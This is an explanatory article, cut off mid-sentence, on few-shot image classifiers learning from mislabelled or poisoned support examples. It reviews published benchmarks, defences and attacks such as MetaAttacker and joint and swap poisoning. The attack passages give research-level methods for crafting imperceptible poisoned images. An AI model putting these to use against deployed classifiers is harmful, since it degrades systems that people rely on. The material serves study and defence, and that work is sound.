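# Few-shot learning from contaminated training examples: attacks, defences and guarantees

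## What is few-shot learning, and how can its training examples be contaminated?

In few-shot learning, a classifier must learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples, usually between one and twenty per class. This matters where labelled data are scarce or expensive, as in medicine or the identification of rare animals. *Learning from Very Few Samples* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) dates the first work on the problem to 2000 and the first use of deep neural networks for it to 2015. It also explains that the problem is hard because each labelled example rules out some of the functions a learner might choose, and a handful of examples rule out very few. A large network trained from scratch on 25 images can fit all 25 and still be wrong about the next one. Few-shot classifiers therefore start with knowledge from earlier training on other data and use the new examples only to specialise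 it.

Suppose a wildlife survey wants to sort camera-trap photographs into wolf, jackal, fox, lynx and otter, and has five labelled photographs of each animal. This is a 5-way 5-shot task; in general, an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples per class. The 25 labelled photographs are the support set, and each new photograph the classifier must label is a query. Random guessing would label one query in five correctly on average.

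For research, such tasks come from large labelled collections. One of the most common, miniImageNet, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained on 64 of those classes, used 16 for tuning and kept 20 for the final test. Training ran in episodes, which are small practice tasks. For each episode, the program picked some training classes at random and drew a few images of each as a support set and others as queries. It built a classifier from the support set, measured its error on the queries, and adjusted the network to reduce that error. This phase is called meta-training. At meta-test, the network receives support sets from the 20 held-out classes, and its score is the average accuracy over many episodes (600 in this case).

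### Four ways to learn from a support set

Every few-shot method is a rule that takes a support set and returns a classifier. These rules differ considerably, and so do the ways a bad example can do harm.

Snell and colleagues proposed the simplest. A network $f$ turns each image into an embedding, a vector placed so that similar images lie close together. The prototype of class $c$ is the mean embedding of its K support examples:

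$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

A query $x$ goes to the class with the nearest prototype. For training, the method turns distances into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(x)-p_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\|f(x)-p_{c'}\|^2)}$$

With squared Euclidean distance, this classifier is linear in the embedding $f(x)$. Expanding the square gives a term $\|f(x)\|^2$ that is the same for every class and can be dropped, which leaves the score $2p_c^\top f(x) - \|p_c\|^2$. All the non-linearity is therefore in the embedding network. With an embedding network of only four convolutional layers, prototypical networks reached 68.2% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet and 49.4% with one example per class, the best results at the time.

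MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, changes the network itself for each task. It starts from weights $\theta$ and takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set $S$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)$$

Here $L_S$ is the error on the support examples and $\alpha$ is the step size. Meta-training searches for the initial weights that minimise the error of the adapted weights $\theta'$ on each task's queries, summed over many tasks. This requires differentiating through the gradient step, which means taking a gradient of a gradient. The result is an initial network that a very small amount of data can change substantially. Finn and colleagues describe this as maximising the sensitivity of new tasks' losses to the weights, but this sensitivity can be a weakness when some of the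 data are bad.

Gradient steps at test time take computation and need tuning. *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) avoids them with a system called CNAPs, in which a second network computes the task's parameters from the support set in a single forward pass, $\psi = g(S)$. Some of these parameters are the weights of the final linear layer, where the column for each class depends on that class's support examples. The rest are pairs of numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that rescale and shift the image network's internal feature maps, replacing a map $m$ with $\gamma m + \beta$. These pairs make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters, but they let the features adapt to the task.

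The remaining method is the plainest and now the usual one. Take a large encoder that somebody else has pretrained, such as CLIP (which OpenAI trained on images with captions) or DINOv2 (which Meta trained on images without labels). Freeze it, compute an embedding for each support example, and fit a linear classifier to the embeddings by minimising

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_i \ell\big(W^\top f(x_i)+b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

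where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and the last term keeps the weights small. This is linear probing. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, a work on provable defences, call it widely used for few-shot classification, and *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which applies it to images of dividing cells, recommends it for small labelled sets because so few parameters need training. Developers of encoders use it as a yardstick too: *DINOv3* (2025), on the successor to DINOv2, gives linear-probe results for twelve small image collections.

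*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for the plain approach. On a standard benchmark of eleven image collections, a linear probe on frozen DINOv3 embeddings averaged 62.0% accuracy with one example per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen. The classifier had to choose among all the classes in each collection (1,000 for ImageNet), rather than among five as in a five-way task. A similar probe on a stronger encoder, with the class names as extra evidence, beat every earlier result on the benchmark at every number of shots. Bensaid and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the encoder and little to the adaptation method.

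Much of the research on contaminated support sets predates this shift and used four-layer networks like those of 2017, so its accuracy figures are for weaker classifiers than people now deploy. Test classes are also no longer guaranteed to be new to the network, because nobody designs a web-scale pretraining collection around a later test. Bensaid and colleagues note that overlap between the pretraining and test data can inflate scores.

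### What can be wrong with a support example

Support examples are contaminated if they are mislabelled or altered. Label noise is accidental mislabelling, while poisoning is deliberate contamination. For a defender, knowing what is wrong with an example is often more useful than knowing who caused it.

*Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) defines three kinds of error that careless or automated labelling might produce. In a random (or symmetric) swap, the jackal folder contains pictures drawn at random from the other animals in the task, such as an otter and a wolf. In a paired swap, all the mislabelled pictures in a folder come from one other class. Those in the jackal folder might all be foxes, as would happen if the labeller could not tell the two animals apart. Liang and colleagues assign every class such a counterpart and redraw the pairs for each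 episode so that a network cannot memorise them. The third kind is the outlier, a picture of something outside the task, such as a deer.

Wrong images are surprisingly hard for a person to spot, even among only 25 pictures. Liang and colleagues show this by printing a 5-way 5-shot support set from miniImageNet with two wrong images in every class and inviting the reader to find them. Some systems also learn many new classes automatically, with no person involved.

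Checking by eye does not catch small perturbations. The attacker leaves the label alone and adds to an image $x$ a pattern $\delta$ too faint to notice, usually with the constraint $\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$, so that each pixel value changes by less than $\epsilon$. A zoologist who inspected the altered photograph would correctly confirm that it shows a jackal, but its embedding may be far from that of the original image.

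The most extreme form of contamination is arbitrary replacement, in which the attacker may replace some number of support examples with any images and any labels. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts Huber's contamination model, in which an adversary can only add bad points to a sample, with strong contamination, in which the adversary sees the sample before choosing which points to replace and with what. Arbitrary replacement is closer to strong contamination, while random swaps and outliers somewhat resemble Huber's model because they don't depend on the other examples.

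For a fixed number of bad examples, arbitrary replacement is the worst case and covers all the others. But a faint perturbation spread over all 25 photographs counts as 25 replacements, so a classifier that can withstand two replaced images may have no protection against it.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning.

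The standard vocabulary for attackers' goals comes from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the United States standards institute. An availability attack is meant to cause general failure, making the wildlife classifier useless on all queries. A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen prediction, such as classifying a particular photograph of a wolf as a fox. It may leave other predictions intact, which makes it harder to notice because overall accuracy barely changes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data so that any later input containing it gets the attacker's label. This requires some control over the queries as well as the training data. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) describes a way to plant a trigger through a support set, using perturbations too faint to see instead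 of a visible patch.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (the attacker knows the model, its settings and its training data) to black-box (the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers), with many degrees of partial knowledge in between. NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong and justifies them mainly as a worst-case test. They are more realistic than they sound for current few-shot learning, because if the encoder is publicly available, the attacker can download it too and may lack only the other support examples.

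The attacker's budget specifies the size of a permitted perturbation, $\epsilon$, whether the attacker controls labels, and how many examples, $T$, the attacker may alter. NIST calls attacks without control over labels clean-label poisoning. Different works count $T$ differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who may alter $T$ examples in the whole support set from one who may alter $T$ in every class. In the wildlife task, $T=2$ means two bad photographs out of 25 on the first count and up to ten on the second. Even on the first count, an attacker with $T=3$ can put all three bad photographs in the jackal folder, where they form a majority.

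Wang and colleagues describe a user who downloads a few support images per class from the internet, but they concede that an attacker may be unable to tamper with a small set from a trusted source. The threat is most plausible when images are collected automatically or come from sources where strangers can upload material, and it is weak when one careful person takes all 25 photographs.

An attacker can also strike at different points. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, write two of the possibilities side by side. Let $g(x,y)$ be the task parameters that a method computes from support images $x$ with labels $y$, and let $L$ be the error on a query $x^*$ whose true label is $y^*$. An attack on the query solves

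$$\max_\delta\; L\big(f(x^*+\delta,\; g(x,y)),\; y^*\big)$$

while an attack on the support set solves

$$\max_\delta\; L\big(f(x^*,\; g(x+\delta,y)),\; y^*\big)$$

The two attacks differ formally only in the position of $\delta$. In practice, a perturbed query spoils one prediction by an otherwise sound classifier, whereas a poisoned support set produces a bad classifier that is then used for every later query. Poisoning is a harder optimisation problem, because the perturbation has to act through the learning rule $g$ and work on queries that the attacker has not seen.

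Contamination can enter at either phase of training. Poisoning usually means tampering with a model while it trains, but Oldewage and colleagues attack a deployed model that has finished meta-training. The support set is training data that arrives after deployment, possibly from a different user each time. Contamination at meta-training is a separate problem, because it damages the embedding or the learning rule and so affects every task that follows. Liang and colleagues assume that the meta-training data are clean because developers gather them offline and with reasonable control. They do add wrong labels to the practice support sets on purpose, so that their network learns to discount them, but they keep the query labels correct. Their assumption is reasonable for a curated collection of 64 classes but less safe for an encoder pretrained on web data, where, according to NIST, an adversary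 with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

### The majority limit

No defence that uses only the support set can always tell which examples are contaminated. Suppose that the jackal folder holds two jackals and three deer. To an ordinary few-shot classifier, the label "jackal" just means class number 2, so the folder could equally well be a jackal class with three outliers or a deer class with two. The images and labels are identical in both cases, so any deterministic procedure returns the same classifier, which must be wrong in at least one of them. A randomised procedure will still fail at least half the time in one of the two cases. A sensible procedure follows the majority and, here, learns to recognise deer.

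The same limit applies in robust statistics, where no estimator can in general tolerate more than 50% bad data, because beyond that point the contamination is indistinguishable from the thing to be estimated. In a class with K examples, the good ones are certain to be in the majority only if at most $\lfloor (K-1)/2 \rfloor$ are bad. That allows two bad examples out of five, one out of three, and none when the class has only one or two examples. A one-shot learner has no other example in the class to check its example against.

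The limit applies when the bad examples all come from the same class. If the three intruders are a deer, a boar and a hare, the two jackals are still the largest group, and a method that looks for clusters may work. Liang and colleagues can therefore test random swaps at 60%, provided no wrong class ties with or outnumbers the right one, but they stop short of 50% for paired swaps. Neighbouring classes can sometimes help too, since three foxes in the jackal folder look suspicious if the fox folder is full of foxes. But if the fox folder also contains three jackals, the support set looks exactly as it would if the two names were switched and only two pictures in each folder were wrong.

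Even a majority of correct examples does not guarantee success. The correct examples must also lie closer together in the embedding than the bad ones, which Liang and colleagues state as an assumption of their methods. Whether this assumption holds depends on the encoder, and an attacker who can move embeddings at will has good reason to break it.

Getting past the limit requires information from outside the support set. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) develops the theory for large samples in which most points are untrustworthy. The best a learner can then do is return a short list of candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth. A very small set of verified examples is enough to pick the right one. Errors in the list carry over to the final choice, and earlier procedures produced rather inaccurate lists, so *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how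 accurate they can be made. The same reasoning applies to a folder of five photographs, though neither paper studies that case. One photograph that a zoologist has confirmed as a jackal would settle the question of the deer. The word "jackal" might also be enough, if the encoder has learned from captions and can relate the name to the images.

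## Why does one bad example do so much damage?

A few bad examples can cost a classifier much of its accuracy even when good ones hold a clear majority in every class. Prototypical networks show the reason in its simplest form. Let $h_1, \dots, h_K$ be the embeddings of one class's support examples, and replace one of them, $h_j$, with $h_j'$. Every other term of the mean stays the same, so the prototype moves by

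$$p' - p = \frac{h_j' - h_j}{K}$$

The damage therefore depends on how far the new embedding is from the old one and on the number of examples in the class, K. In few-shot learning K is small by definition, and taking the mean does not limit the distance.

Suppose that embeddings are points on a line. Class A has five examples, all at 0, and class B has its prototype at 10, so the boundary between them is at 5. If one of A's examples is moved to −50, A's prototype shifts to −10, and the boundary, still halfway between the prototypes, shifts to 0. If A's queries scatter evenly around 0, about half of them now fall on B's side. Moving an example away from B gives B more room because the classifier only compares distances to the prototypes, and A's prototype has moved away from A's queries. If class A had 100 examples, the same change would move its prototype to −0.5 and the boundary to 4.75,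 and few queries would change sides.

An ordinary labelling mistake does less damage. A picture of B labelled A has an embedding near 10, which moves A's prototype to 2 and the boundary to 6. The classifier still gets all of B's queries right if they lie between 9 and 11, but it gets more of them wrong if many lie close to the boundary, as they do with a weak encoder.

### What wrong labels cost

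The fullest measurements on small networks come from the 2022 benchmark of Liang and colleagues. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and from tieredImageNet, a larger collection of about 780,000 images, and averaged each score over 10,000 test episodes. To compare the learning rules rather than the features, they gave every method except MAML the same frozen four-layer network. They put the same number of wrong images into every class. The figures below are accuracies on miniImageNet with random swaps, in per cent. The oracle is a prototypical network that uses only the correct images.

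| Classifier | No wrong images | 1 of 5 wrong | 2 of 5 wrong | 3 of 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 68.3 | 62.4 | 51.4 | 38.3 |
| Linear classifier | 66.7 | 58.4 | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| MAML | 63.3 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 31.0 |
| Oracle | 68.2 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 56.9 |

Random guessing would score 20%. The results on tieredImageNet were similar, with prototypical networks falling from 71.4% to 55.1% when each class had two wrong images.

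A wrong image both misleads the classifier and takes the place of a good image. With two wrong images per class, the oracle uses only the three good ones and scores 62.6%. Of the 16.9 points that prototypical networks lose, about 5.7 therefore come from the missing good images and 11.2 from the bad ones. Liang and colleagues' defences, a median in place of the mean and a learned weighting of the examples, aim to reduce the second loss.

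The damage shrinks quickly as K, the number of examples per class, grows. One wrong image per class lowers the accuracy of prototypical networks by 13.8 points with three examples per class, 5.8 with five and 1.9 with ten. This decline is faster than the $1/K$ in the formula, probably because slightly shifting a well-placed boundary has little effect on accuracy. When the boundary in the line example moves from 5 to 6, the classifier starts getting B's queries between those points wrong but A's queries there right, and the gains and losses nearly cancel. For small shifts, the net loss grows roughly with the square of the shift. Losing a good example also does more harm when a class has only three.

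Prototypical networks are less affected than the classifiers fitted by gradient steps. With one wrong image per class, the linear classifier loses 8.2 points and MAML loses 10.0. Liang and colleagues do not test why, but the usual classification loss suggests a possible reason. Each example influences the classifier in proportion to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the example's label. As fitting goes on, this gap shrinks for correctly labelled examples, so their influence fades, while a mislabelled example keeps its influence until the classifier fits it too. Prototypical networks instead use a mean, which gives every example the same weight throughout. The lasting influence of mislabelled examples puts linear probing at a disadvantage, although the penalty on large weights limits the effect somewhat.

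### Which wrong images do the most harm

The kind of error matters as well as the number. When two of the five images in each class were wrong, prototypical networks scored 57.1% with outliers, 51.4% with random swaps and 47.8% with paired swaps. The oracle's score is the same in all three cases, so the harm beyond the loss of good images is 5.5, 11.2 and 14.8 points respectively. Three outliers per class did about as much damage as two paired swaps, lowering the score to 47.0%.

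Liang and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which the wrong images shift the prototype. A swapped image shifts its prototype towards another class in the task, and in a paired swap all the wrong images shift it towards the same class. A small calculation shows how much this shared direction can matter. Suppose the centres of the five animal classes are all 10 units apart, so that the boundary between any two is 5 units from each centre, and 40% of the images in every folder are wrong.

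- If the wrong images come in equal parts from the four other classes, every prototype moves halfway towards the middle of the task. The prototypes are closer together, but the boundaries between them stay where they were.
- If the wrong images in the jackal folder are all foxes, and those in the fox folder are all lynxes, the boundary between jackal and fox passes only 1.9 units from the centre of the fox class. Many foxes will then count as jackals.

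Real random swaps fall between these cases. Two wrong images cannot be drawn equally from four classes, so by chance each folder's prototype is pulled toward some classes more than others. When prototypes lie closer together, ordinary variation between sets of five photographs also tilts the boundaries more.

A deer in the jackal folder may move the jackal prototype as far as a fox would. But embeddings have many dimensions, and most directions don't lead towards any of the other four animals. The example at −50 on the line was also an outlier. It did so much damage because a line has only two directions and nothing limited how far out the example could lie. Ordinary photographs rarely lie that far out in a harmful direction, but an attacker can search for one that does.

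Patterned errors are also worse than random ones in text classification with far more data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on 2,818 examples. Mislabelling 20% of them lowered its score by 3.4 points when the errors were random and by 7.4 points when they mixed up pairs of easily confused classes. A single example has little influence in a set of that size, so the extra harm comes from the pattern. This is a concern for hand-labelled support sets, where such mix-ups are likely.

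### Larger encoders

In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) computed plain mean prototypes with a frozen vision transformer, a much larger kind of image network than the one in the 2022 benchmark, and reached 98.3% on clean 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet. The comparison with 68.3% somewhat overstates the newer encoder's advantage, because it had trained on ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet's pictures, and because they divided the classes differently. Still, when an encoder separates classes this well, the boundary between them should be able to move some distance before many queries fall on the wrong side.

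How far queries lie from a class boundary depends on the subject. With five examples per class, the same encoder scored 82.8% on satellite images and about 39% on photographs of skin lesions. In tasks like the skin-lesion one, many queries already lie on or near a boundary, so even a small shift will change their labels.

Direct tests with wrong labels are less encouraging than the miniImageNet score. *DETA* (2023) covers six pretrained encoders on ten image collections, with ten images per class and a varying number of classes. For most encoders, the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the support set for 40 steps and assigned each query to the nearest class mean. The table shows two of the results without a defence alongside Liang and colleagues' 10-shot scores for the small network. DeiT is an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels.

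| Accuracy (%) by share of wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, miniImageNet | 73.7 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 51.4 | 32.3 |
| CLIP, ten collections | 75.3 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 53.3 | 36.9 |
| DeiT, ten collections | 82.5 | 80.0 | 74.3 | 64.1 | 44.9 |

The better encoders start higher but lose about as many points. With 50% wrong labels, the small network loses 22 points, CLIP 22 and DeiT 18. The tasks differ, so the rows are not a controlled comparison. Fine-tuning also lets wrong labels alter the encoder, which cannot happen when the encoder is frozen. The figures show that pretraining alone does not protect against wrong labels, but we cannot tell from them how well a frozen modern encoder would perform.

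Even among small networks, one with better features on clean data can still lose more accuracy when the support set is contaminated. Liang and colleagues tried a second four-layer network with a different training objective. It scored 69.7% on clean support sets, slightly more than the original, but 47.5% with two random swaps per class, about four points less than the original.

*Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025), a follow-up with the same six encoders, used outliers instead of wrong labels. Its results don't fit the earlier ranking, in which outliers were the mildest kind of contamination. When 10% of the support images were outliers, the encoders lost four to six points, compared with two or three for the same share of wrong labels. At 50%, the two kinds of error did similar damage. The number of classes may be part of the reason. In a task with many classes, randomly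 swapped images come from many different classes and their effects largely cancel, as in the first case of the calculation above. This removes much of what made them more harmful than outliers. The earlier ranking is therefore most reliable for tasks with few classes and fixed embeddings.

### Correct examples that do the same damage

The formula for the shift contains embeddings but no labels, so a correctly labelled photograph with an unusual embedding moves a prototype exactly as a mislabelled one with the same embedding would. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, looked for the worst possible support sets made up of unaltered, correctly labelled images.

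The search for the worst support set divides the 600 images of each class into 400 candidates for the support set and 200 queries, then starts from a random support set. For each place in the set in turn, it tries every candidate from the right class and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the queries. It makes three passes over the whole set. In one task with a single example for each of five classes, accuracy was 73.5% with the initial snail picture and 53.8% with the worst one. Switching to the worst red pepper picture as well lowered accuracy to 37%, and after all five classes it was 2.9%.

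On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, prototypical networks averaged 9.5% accuracy with the worst support sets, 70.6% with random ones and 85.3% with the best. Across six methods and three image collections, worst-case accuracy with five examples per class was between 5% and 18%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Using ten examples per class raised worst-case accuracy only a little, to 15.4% for prototypical networks on miniImageNet. Accuracy below chance means the classifier is systematically wrong, with most queries closer to some other class than to their own.

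Agarwal and colleagues argue that ordinary pictures can do the damage, not only mislabelled or odd ones. Most of the pictures they inspected looked like normal members of their class, with a few doubtful cases such as a mobile phone under "telephone". The search also succeeded with ten examples per class, and if only mislabelled or odd pictures did damage, it would have needed ten of them in each class. In one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 support sets that the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy, though this overstates how common such sets are, because the search steers towards them.

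Agarwal and colleagues argue that one bad example can do so much damage when classes are wide relative to the distance between them. In one test task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy, so the classes were easy to separate. Trained on the worst single image per class, it reached 2.9%. When a class is wide, one example is a poor guide to its position, and a line through two badly placed points can run in almost any direction. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes with one example each, Agarwal and colleagues prove that nearly any draw is safe if the distance between the classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a typical point in $d$ dimensions lies only about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations from its class's centre. But even a gap of that order is much wider than ordinary classification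 needs.

They also tried to remove the weakness by meta-training on worst-case support sets. For one method, this raised worst-case accuracy on the training classes from 9.7% to 93.5%, but accuracy on new classes stayed at about 5%. The network had learned to keep the training classes compact and far apart, but it did not do the same for new classes.

The search had an advantage over a random draw because it used the correct answers to the queries and chose every image in the support set from hundreds of candidates. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such images are not common. Their figures show what an attacker could achieve by choosing among genuine photographs, but are a poor guide to the risk in a random draw.

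Accuracy can still depend heavily on which examples are drawn, even with a newer encoder. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned a small version of DINOv2 on satellite images with one clean example per class. Across random draws of those examples, the 95% interval for accuracy on a single task ran from under 50% to over 80%. Accuracy also depended on the choice of learning rates, ranging from around 20% to more than 60% on one such task.

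Contamination is therefore only one way to exploit a sensitivity that few-shot classifiers already have. It is still responsible for the losses in the benchmarks, because lucky and unlucky draws affect the clean and contaminated scores alike and average out over thousands of episodes. A single task offers no such comparison, so if the wildlife classifier gets half its queries wrong, that alone is not evidence that somebody mislabelled any of the 25 photographs. The labels might all be correct.

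## How do attackers craft poisoned support examples, and how well do they work?

Agarwal and colleagues searched for the worst support sets using only existing photographs. An attacker who can edit pixels can also look for a faint pattern that moves an ordinary picture's embedding in a harmful direction.

### Making the classifier fail in general

An attacker who wants the classifier to fail on all queries has to solve a two-level problem. On the inner level, the victim's learning rule turns the altered support set into a classifier. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the changes that maximise this classifier's total error $L$ on a set of labelled queries. The attacker may alter only a limited number of support images and may not change any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Attackers solve this problem approximately by making many small adjustments. After each one, they use the learning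 rule to build a new classifier and calculate which pixel changes would raise its error further.

That calculation has to pass backwards through the learning rule. In prototypical networks this is easy, because a support image $x_i$ of class $c$ affects the error only through the prototype $p_c$. With $h_i$ for the image's embedding, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_c}$$

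The last factor is the direction in which moving the prototype raises the error fastest, and it is the same for every image in the class. The changes to five jackal images therefore all push the prototype the same way and add up, whereas random noise on those images would push it in five unrelated directions. In MAML, each image affects the weights at every gradient step, so the calculation has to go back through all the steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) report in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* that a version of the attack that saves computation by omitting second derivatives has little effect once MAML takes several steps.

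The attacker also has to work without the real queries, which usually don't exist yet. MetaAttacker, by Xu and colleagues, uses the support set in their place. It trains the classifier on the altered images and measures the error on the originals. The originals come from the same classes as the future queries, so a classifier that gets them wrong will probably get the queries wrong too. *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021) describes an attacker who instead collects extra labelled images of the same classes, called the seed query set, and maximises the error on those. A fuller study followed in 2022.

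MetaAttacker also selects which images to alter. There are about 3.3 million ways to pick ten images out of 25, so it picks them greedily, one at a time. It first tries each image and keeps the one that does the most harm. It then repeatedly adds the image that does the most harm together with those already chosen, until it has ten. This takes 205 trials, but it can miss the most harmful combination.

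Xu and colleagues tested MetaAttacker on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, changing pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table shows MAML's accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 tasks, for three different numbers of gradient steps on the support set.

| Images altered, out of 25 | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
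| 5 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |

When MetaAttacker altered ten images, MAML did worse than the same network fine-tuned from random weights, which reached between 23.4% and 27.5% accuracy, so the attack removed the entire benefit of meta-training. Random noise of the same size on ten images lowered accuracy by only about one point.

These faint changes also do more harm than wrong labels. In the benchmark of Liang and colleagues, mislabelling one image in each of the five classes lowered MAML's accuracy by 10 points, while altering five images with MetaAttacker lowered it by between 26 and 38. The comparison is rough, because MetaAttacker could choose any five images and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which the clean classifier scored above 55%.

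More gradient steps made MAML somewhat harder to damage, which Xu and colleagues call intriguing but do not explain. This protection nearly disappeared when ten images were altered. The attack did less damage on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, even though the attacker could change each pixel by 30% of the brightness range. One altered image lowered the accuracy of one-step MAML from 99.0% to 96.2%, and ten lowered it to 61.4%.

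### Harming one class through another

MetaAttacker can also target a single class by maximising the error on that class's examples alone. When Xu and colleagues altered all five images of the chosen class, MAML recognised only about 10% of that class's queries. Researchers have also used single-class attacks to test detectors of poisoned support sets.

In a further test, the attacker could change only examples from one class other than the chosen one. In the wildlife task, this would mean altering photographs of foxes so that the classifier stops recognising jackals. The attack worked on MAML, most clearly when MAML took a single gradient step, and on SNAIL, a network that reads the labelled support examples as a sequence and then labels the query. It hardly affected prototypical networks, although they were as vulnerable as the others to changes within the chosen class.

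The learning rules suggest why. In a prototypical network, altered fox images move only the fox prototype, and a jackal query is classified as a fox only if that prototype ends up closer to it than the jackal prototype. Faint changes will rarely move the prototype that far when classes lie far apart, as they do in Omniglot, the dataset for which Xu and colleagues report this comparison. In MAML, every support image alters weights that all the classes share, so a user worried about one class has to check the support images for every class.

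### Joint optimisation with extra queries

Oldewage and colleagues ran their 2022 tests on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines varied image collections, including aircraft, birds and sketches. Its tasks vary in size, with up to 500 images in a support set. They mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, a variant of CNAPs that classifies queries by their distance to prototypes. They altered 20% of the support images, across all classes, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range.

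For comparison, Oldewage and colleagues tried a much simpler method, which they call the swap attack. The attacker first makes several ordinary adversarial images separately, adding to each query a faint pattern that makes a finished classifier mislabel it. The attacker then puts these images into the support set with their correct labels. The name refers to the images swapping the role of query for that of support example. This attack takes far less computation because the calculation passes through the finished classifier and not through the learning rule.

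The accuracies below are in per cent. The average covers all ten collections tested.

| Collection | No attack | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| Flowers | 89.1 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Sketches | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
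| Handwritten digits | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |
| Average of ten | 65.3 | 11.7 | 21.3 | 51.2 |

The joint attack is highly effective on photographs and works much better than the swap attack. It is less effective on sketches and digits, which fits the result for Omniglot. The gap of about ten points between the two middle columns shows that part of its effect is specific to the seed queries, but most of it carries over to images the attacker never saw. Oldewage and colleagues got similar results with MAML, prototypical networks and the original CNAPs. Their results can't be used to rank the joint attack against MetaAttacker, because the victim models and data differed.

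### The attack that did not transfer

All these results are for white-box attacks. Oldewage and colleagues expected the joint attack to keep its lead when they built the poison on one model and used it against another, since ordinary adversarial images are known to transfer well. They made the test easy by using similar models. Every model was a Simple CNAPs with one of two 18-layer image networks, which had trained on the same data under similar conditions. The models could also differ in whether they used task-specific rescaling of the feature maps.

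| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100, half the support set altered, by up to 30%** | | | |
| Same model: A with rescaling | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Transfer to A without rescaling | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| Transfer to B without rescaling | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| **ImageNet, altered by up to 10%** | | | |
| Same model: A without rescaling | 54.1 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
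| Transfer to A with rescaling | 58.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 |
| Transfer to B without rescaling | 45.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 |

The percentages in the headings are the largest permitted change per pixel. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the joint attack still lowers network B's accuracy by 11 points, but the low-compute attack does about as much damage. On ImageNet, the low-compute attack does more damage than the joint one. Oddly, it harms the other two models far more than the one the attacker used to build it.

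On CIFAR-100, the poison transferred well only when the attacker altered the entire support set. In that case, with changes of up to 30%, network B's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 10.2% under the joint attack and to 9.0% under the swap attack.

Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that two networks may arrange the same images differently, so a push towards a boundary in one embedding may not lead towards a boundary in the other. The second is that the optimisation overfits to details of one network, or of the particular clean images that share the support set with the poison.

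To reduce the mismatch, they gave the attacker some of the target model's own predictions and relabelled the attacker's support set to agree with them. Network B's accuracy under the joint attack fell to 19.2%, compared with 28.9% without the relabelling. But relabelling also strengthened the swap attack, which lowered accuracy to 21.4%, and the difference between the two attacks was still not statistically significant. Mismatch evidently explains part of the poor transfer, but these results give no reason to prefer the joint attack.

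The remedies for overfitting achieved less:

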